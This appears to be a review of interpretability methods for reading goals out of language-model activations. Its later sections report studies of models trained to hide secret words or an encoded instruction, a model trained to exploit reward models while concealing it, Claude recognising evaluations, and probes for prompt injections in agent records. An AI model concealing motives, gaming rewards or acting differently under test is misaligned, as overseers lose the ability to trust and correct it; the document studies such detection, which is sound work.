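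The researchers trained five designs of SAE on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most of what was left. The reconstruction kept improving long after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold needed, which indicates dilution. On the curve for years, some latents tracked the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

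This could easily happen to an ad hoc category, because closeness to an ideal is also a matter of degree. A model helping someone on a diet might arrange foods along a curve from celery to doughnuts. If one latent covered the low end, another the middle, and a third the high end, a researcher would see three features and might never notice that they formed one scale.

Bhalla and colleagues try to put such pieces back together by looking at which latents are active at the same time. They set sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit the model

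P(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Strong values of either sign suggest that two latents belong to the same manifold. Latents for Tuesday and Friday, for example, would have a negative value because they would rarely be active at once. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, about how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

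The researchers describe this kind of grouping as an unreliable workaround. It is also hard to apply to a new category, because the fit needs many examples and the category may exist in only one prompt. Someone who already knew the goal could write hundreds of similar prompts, but a monitor looking for an unknown goal could not.

### Assumptions built into each design

The concepts an SAE can find also depend on how its encoder selects which latents to activate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the assumptions behind several designs. In the ordinary design, which sets negative values to zero, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so such a boundary needs to separate a concept from everything else. In a TopK SAE, the latents compete to activate, and concepts need to differ in angle. This design also gives every concept the same number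 of latents, however complicated it is.

To test the last point, the researchers made artificial clusters of points with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE's error for a cluster fell below 20 percent of the variance only when K exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs adapted better. A fixed K might likewise be enough for an activation early in a text but too small for a later one that reflects much more context.

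Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, which compares an activation with stored points and activates the latents for the nearest ones. On another artificial dataset, with a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, SpaDE's best latent identified the cluster perfectly. The best latents of the ordinary design scored no more than .5 on a scale from 0 to 1. SpaDE also did well on a small image dataset with ten classes.

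However, distance could be a poor guide to goal-derived categories. A dog and a photo album are far apart in most respects, so SpaDE would probably give them separate latents unless the model had already moved their representations closer together. An ordinary latent pointing towards "irreplaceable and portable" could cover both. Hindupur and colleagues also focused on mutually exclusive concepts, but a dog can be both a mammal and something worth saving. So although SpaDE was best at finding separate clusters, it may be bad at finding groups that cut across them.

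### Separating old information from new

Some newer methods build continuity across tokens into the dictionary. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level properties of a text, such as its meaning and the speaker's intent, stay roughly constant from token to token, while low-level properties vary. The method reserves part of the dictionary for high-level properties and trains the latents in that part to activate similarly on nearby tokens. A goal would fit this assumption well as long as it didn't change partway through the text.

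Lubana and colleagues make a weaker assumption in their own method, Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a part that the context can supply and a part that is new:

xₜ ≈ Dpₜ + Dnₜ

To compute the predictable part pₜ, the method uses attention to take a weighted average over codes for earlier tokens. The current activation supplies the query, so it helps decide which earlier tokens count most. The new part then has to describe what is left:

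nₜ = f(Dᵀ(xₜ − Dpₜ))

The function f keeps only the largest strengths, as in an ordinary SAE. The limit on active latents applies to nₜ alone, so the assumption of independence now covers only the information that each token adds. Lubana and colleagues accept that even this may be wrong. (For the conference version of 2026, Lubana and colleagues renamed the method "Temporal SAE", so two different methods now have almost the same name.)

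The matrix D is still a fixed dictionary, but the predictable part can now use any number of its columns. In Gemma-2-2B, about 2,000 latents contributed to the predictable part, although their combined pattern varied along only 20 to 30 directions, compared with about 400 for the new part. Nobody could interpret 2,000 strengths one by one, so researchers have to study the predictable part through its overall shape. The new part still consists of a few latents that they can label in the usual way.

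The method reconstructed activations about as accurately as the SAEs did. To see what each part contained, the researchers separated the activations over a text into slow and fast changes, much as an audio filter separates bass from treble. They then compared each with the codes, using a measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1:

| | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
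| Ordinary SAEs (three designs) | .35 to .37 | .54 |
| Predictable part | .75 | .18 |
| New part | .19 | .75 |

Ordinary SAEs thus reflect slow changes to some extent, but much less clearly than the predictable part does.

The difference also appeared in 50 short stories that the researchers had GPT-5 write, each with abrupt changes of event. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike if both tokens belonged to the same event. SAE codes tended to group tokens by the word itself, such as one "and" with another from elsewhere in the story. In a story about a fire, SAE codes would be more likely to group "dog" with an earlier "dog" than with "photo album" in the same scene.

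The method worked less well in a late layer of Llama, where the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers may discard context that the next word doesn't need, so ordinary SAEs could work better there.

### The hidden grid as a test

Lubana and colleagues tested the methods on a structure that exists only in the context. They gave Gemma-2-2B a 500-token random walk on a three-by-three grid of words and plotted the codes for each word along their main directions of variation. The predictable part showed the grid clearly, while the SAE codes and the new part showed it only partly.

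They also tried to change the model's position on the grid by replacing the representation of the last word with that of a different word, then checked whether the model predicted neighbours of the new position. This worked for four of the nine words with the predictable part and for none with the SAEs. It also worked for two of those four words with the new part, so the split between the two parts was not complete.

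This is some evidence that SAE codes are a poor tool for editing a structure the model has picked up from context. The evidence is fairly weak, since even the better method failed for most of the words.

Temporal Feature Analysis could make the grid look sharper than it is in the model. Its predictable part is an average over earlier tokens, and in a random walk, recent words tend to be close together on the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* shows that averaging neighbours is enough to turn random vectors into a clear grid. The method probably did not create the grid from nothing, because a plot of the model's own activations shows it too. As a control, one could give each word a fixed random vector, run a walk of these vectors through the trained method, and see whether a grid appears.

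Even an accurate picture of the structure doesn't show that the model uses it. The models that Lepori and colleagues tested often failed to use a clear map, even when given a longer walk.

Steering is a better test of whether a model uses information about the whole context. Kowalyshyn and colleagues steered a model from the ring towards the grid by adding a direction, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A direction computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Which map applies is the kind of slowly changing information that Temporal Feature Analysis is designed to find. But the researchers found this direction without a dictionary, because they knew which map each run came from.

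### Latents with a memory

Temporal Feature Analysis needs a large attention module, with about a billion extra parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. The persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues adds only one number per latent. Its encoder first computes a strength aⱼ for each latent j from the current activation, as usual. It then mixes this with what the latent has carried over from the previous token:

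hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The method reconstructs the activation from h instead of a. Training sets λⱼ, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance which latents are slow. Here λⱼ measures persistence and is unrelated to the penalty λ in the SAE formula. The carried-over strength halves after one token if λⱼ is .5, after about 69 tokens if it is .99, and after about 693 if it is .999, the maximum.

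Most latents were fast, and a few were very slow. Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs. Fast latents were most active on nouns, relative to how common nouns are. Slow latents were most active on punctuation and conjunctions, where a model may gather information from the preceding text. Slow latents were also harder to label automatically. In Gemma-2-2B, labels for the slowest 1 percent scored .79 at predicting when a latent would be active, compared with .89 for the fastest half.

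The slow latents carried information about a text's topic. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects into one sequence and trained probes to identify the current subject. A probe using the slowest latents did nearly as well as one using latents chosen with the subject labels.

They also tried the method on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They used records of agents that had read an injection but not followed it, so later misbehaviour could not reveal the injection. They ran these records through Gemma-2-2B, which served as an external monitor, then trained a probe at the end of the suspicious passage and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast latents and ordinary SAEs were most accurate at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance, while slow latents kept a clearer signal.

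Some of this persistence comes from the tool, though it sounds like what a monitor for long-lasting goals would need. If λⱼ is .999, the formula keeps 70 percent of a latent's strength after 350 tokens, even if the model's activations no longer contain any trace of the injection. Luo and colleagues suggest that the signal lasts partly because of this stored strength and partly because the same latents become active again. Repeating the test with only the fresh strengths aⱼ would help separate the two causes. The difference matters a great deal for finding out what a model is still trying to do, but it may not matter for a monitor that only has to remember that an injection occurred.

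To test for an effect on the monitor, the researchers asked it whether an injection had occurred and shifted its activations along directions taken from different sets of latents. The slow latents changed its answer the most and in the most consistent direction. The monitor's judgement is therefore sensitive to these directions, but the experiment does not show that the information had remained in its activations. The researchers also did not test whether slow latents affected the agent that originally read the injection.

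### Where a goal would appear

A goal that lasts over many tokens should show up in the slow or predictable part of the activations. If a prompt begins by describing a fire, the context can supply that fact at every later token. But the slow part also contains the topic, language, style and speaker's identity, which last just as long. None of these experiments gave a model a goal that groups unlike things, so none shows that the slow part contains a goal-derived category.

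The goal stays the same throughout a list, but membership can change with each item. For a dog, a telephone directory and a photo album, the answer goes from yes to no and back to yes. Llama-70B marks matching items when the question comes before the list, and these marks would change as fast as the items do. A method that separates slow from fast information could therefore put the goal in one part and the members in the other. Temporal Feature Analysis might also put some of the marks in the predictable part, since its attention step could copy them from earlier matching items.

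The album, laptop and piano from the earlier example would make a good test, because the album belongs with the laptop in a fire and with the piano after a flood. Researchers could put either event before the same long list of objects, analyse the activations for each object, and check whether the album's predictable part moves closer to the laptop's in the fire run and to the piano's in the flood run. To test whether the model uses this difference, they could replace the predictable part in the flood run with the one from the fire run and see whether the model now chooses the laptop over the piano.

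An experiment could also cancel the goal partway through. If the prompt says halfway through that the fire was a false alarm, a model that has understood this should stop sorting the objects for a rescue almost at once. A latent that takes 693 tokens to lose half its strength would continue to indicate a fire long afterwards.

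## Describing a model's state in words instead of listing features

A method such as Temporal Feature Analysis may isolate the part of an activation that carries a lasting goal, but researchers still have to work out what the goal is. If no latent represents it, they need another way to describe it. Ordinary language is an obvious choice because people often make up phrases for new categories, as students did when Barsalou asked them to name what four items had in common. For example, "things light enough to carry out" describes a category that probably has no latent in any dictionary. Language can also express conditions that a weighted sum of latents can't, such as that a present be "funny and cheap, or elegant and lasting".

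Single words are not enough to describe a concept that a model builds for a goal. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of the method that gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. The original averages the effect of small changes in an activation over many positions in a text, and some positions add mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters and largely discards the ones that give poor results. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but its output is still a list of words. For example, "carry", "light" and "fire" could describe either things light enough to carry out of a fire or things to carry for lighting one.

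### Asking questions about an activation

To get whole sentences, researchers train a second language model to read activations. An early version of this was LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how they train it on sets of an activation, a question and an answer:

1. An existing language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it.
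2. The target model, which is the one under study, processes a conversation that includes the instruction. The researchers store its activations.
3. A copy of the target model receives these activations in place of words, together with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?". Training adjusts the copy until it gives the right answer.

In some examples, the activations come only from the user's message, so the copy has to detect traces of an instruction it doesn't receive directly.

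In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model to answer any question about an activation. They kept the questions about instructions and added two more tasks. In one, the model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other, it receives up to 20 consecutive activations and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Examples for this second task can come from any text because they need no labels. They used about a million examples in total and named the trained models activation oracles.

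To insert an activation v, they put a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt and change the placeholder's own activation h, in an early layer, to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can handle vectors from different layers, including the difference between two activations. However, a tiny difference between two runs then gives the oracle the same input as a large one in the same direction.

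The most demanding test used information that was missing from the prompt. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle identified the secret word 21 percent of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues had trained the oracle only on the original Gemma, so it could not have learned the secret words during its own training.

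Another test used something closer to a goal: an instruction that a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed without revealing it. The instruction was written in base64, a standard way of encoding text. The oracle identified it 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. But the encoded instruction was in the prompt, so the oracle may have recovered the string and decoded it.

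*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its published code and trained model, though the researchers did not count this as evidence against the method. They tried a simpler approach without training on a small Qwen model, averaging the activations over a scientific document and inserting the result into a new prompt. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt began like an abstract, the continuations contained weak traces of the topic, but 100 of 500 collapsed into repetition. Without training, a model's ability to describe an activation seems quite limited.

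### Answers that come from the prompt

An oracle can also answer correctly for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and then answers from that text, as any reader could.

Suppose a prompt describes a house fire and lists a dog and a photo album, and the target model evaluates each object separately. The activation for "dog" still contains some information about the fire. The oracle is also a language model, and its training text included many descriptions of house fires, so it can infer from this information that people would save the dog. If a researcher asked what the dog and the album had in common, the oracle could describe very well a category that the target model had never formed.

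Probes have a similar weakness, but a linear probe can only add up properties, whereas an oracle can reason about them. The oracle is also trained to predict nearby tokens, which gives it practice in reconstructing text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests partial remedies, including better training conversations and activations from several layers and positions. These may well make the answers more accurate, but activations from more positions also give the oracle more of the prompt to reconstruct.

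A question put to an oracle can suggest its own answer. For example, "Which things does the model want to save?" already implies that the model has a group of things to save. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted the oracles' scores by about 10 percent. One oracle made up a story about memorable brand names to explain a reply about bypassing electronic locks.

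### From an activation to words and back

The "rabbit" and "mouse" experiment used a natural language autoencoder, which needs no question about the activation it describes. It uses two more copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description is good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

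The two copies can't do this at first, and the verbalizer produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The verbalizer then wrote several descriptions of each activation, and further training made the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

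The researchers measured success as

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The first stage reached about .3 to .4 and the second .6 to .8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the figure only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in their meaning and not in a code hidden in the wording.

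Reconstruction gives some protection against invented claims, because a false claim should not help recover the activation. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true ones increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

This check has two further weaknesses for an ad hoc category. First, the error covers the whole activation, as it does for an SAE, so a description can omit a small component that carries the category and still score well. Second, the reconstructor is also a language model. Given a description that mentions the fire, the dog and the album, it could infer that the dog and the album belong together, and so produce an accurate reconstruction even if the description never named the category.

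Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions quote the prompt. During training, a description cannot contain the whole prompt, because they limit descriptions to under 500 tokens and use longer texts. A short prompt about a house fire would easily fit in a description.

### Checking what a description claims

The descriptions contain many false claims about the prompt. For a text on Korean historical records, one description included a source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text, such as whether it mentions a fire, by reading it. They have no such check for claims about the model's state, such as whether it has grouped the dog with the album.

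SAEs offer a partial check on the descriptions. The descriptions generally agreed with the latents active on the same tokens but were often more specific. For things to save from a fire, the latents might confirm "irreplaceable" and "portable" but not their combination, which is the part that matters here.

A more convincing check came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model replied in Russian, although the prompt gave little reason to expect it. The prompt did mention vodka, but the references began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. Across five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned any other. The researchers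 suspected faulty training data and later found foreign-language prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

Researchers can also change the situation and check whether the descriptions change with it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in under 1 percent of ordinary conversations. More realistic versions of the test prompts produced fewer such descriptions or about the same number. The method also flagged two of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, both of which were about designing tests. Researchers can therefore mistake the topic of a text for the model's view of its own situation. Similarly, a description might mention rescue just because the text is about a fire.

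### A purpose behind unlike behaviours

The test that comes closest to a goal-derived category involved a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training text included documents about an invented research paper on reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The paper listed 52 behaviours that reward models supposedly score highly, such as putting chocolate in recipes and not recommending a visit to the doctor. Researchers then trained the model to adopt 47 of these behaviours and to hide that it was doing so. The only thing the behaviours have in common is their purpose, which is to get a high score.

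An AI agent had to find the model's purpose. With a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without one, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had latents for single behaviours, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agent found none for exploiting reward models. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents. The gap therefore seems to come from what this particular SAE learned, and a different fixed dictionary of features could have filled it.

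This is good evidence that a description can name a purpose when the latents show only the separate items that belong to it. But the documents had already named the purpose and listed those items, so the model didn't need to build the category during the conversation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbalizer from a copy of the altered model, so it had been trained on the same documents and may have taken the motive from that training rather than from the state it was describing. The guessing game is a cleaner test in this respect because its oracle came from the original model. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from an autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular preferences.

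### Editing the description

An intervention can show whether the content of a description affects what the model does. In the "mouse" experiment, the edited text contained the words that the model then produced, so the edit may only have made those words more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number in a prompt that also included a formula rewarding even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

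The descriptions did mention a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead. Since the edit changed only whether even numbers were described as good or bad, it seems to have affected something the model used to choose a number. The effect is fragile, though. The model's choice between odd and even depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

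As with other steering, this kind of edit adds a new direction to the activation, so it could work even if the original description was invented. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructor's version of the edited text is a stricter test, because the description then has to supply everything the model needs from that activation. With the poem, full replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "mouse" when applied at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

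### Teaching the model a new word

Researchers can also invent a name for a category that has none. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add an invented word to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the vector the model receives whenever the word appears. The training examples pair requests such as "Give me a ~concept answer" with answers that share some property. The researchers then ask the model what the word means.

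The researchers test a model's description of an invented word by putting the description in the word's place, which they call plug-in evaluation. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, where the invented word stood for very short, single-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms, the model offered "lack", which the researchers took for a failure. They then asked for a recipe for tiramisu and "a lack answer", and the model replied with a few words, mainly the ingredients and "Repeat". Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse style, so "lack" was the better description for this model, although no person would have chosen it.

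The example shows why descriptions shouldn't be judged by how sensible they sound. "Lack" worked even though it sounded wrong, and a plausible phrase about saving valuables could misdescribe what the model is doing. Longer descriptions can be less exact. In one reply about a word that stood for incorrect answers, Gemma referred to truncated sentences and random characters, which are a different kind of fault.

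New words can also be combined. Hewitt and colleagues had a model follow up to three at once, using words for short answers, answers that contain numbers, and "likely" answers, a more complex concept. This worked better than showing the model a few examples, especially when the combination included "likely". The result is encouraging because ad hoc categories often combine several conditions, but the researchers had trained each word on its own dataset.

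Researchers could apply the method to a rescue by training a word on the objects a model had chosen to save. But many different vectors might lead to the same choices, so the trained vector might not match anything in the original activations. A single prompt may also provide too few choices to train on. The plug-in test is more widely useful because it works for any description. Researchers could give a verbalizer's description of the category to a fresh copy of the model, without the original prompt, and check whether both pick the same things from a new list. This would show whether the description captures the model's choices, including any that a person would find strange.

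### How far researchers rely on these tools

In his December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

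Part of the reason is that monitors can rely less on what models write down. Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even so, he does not consider the tools for reading activations reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute. They write about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a text of more than about 10,000 tokens. A researcher therefore has to choose which tokens to describe, and this choice matters when looking for a temporary grouping. If the list comes before the goal, as in some of the experiments with filter heads, descriptions of the items cannot reveal which ones belong to the group, because the model processed the items before it reached the goal.

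Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test their method on a category that a model had just built for a new goal. Their tests with secret words, encoded instructions and the preferences of reward models show that a describer can recover something the visible text does not state. But in each case, somebody had trained the hidden content into the model or written it into the prompt, and the model did not have to work out which dissimilar things belonged together.
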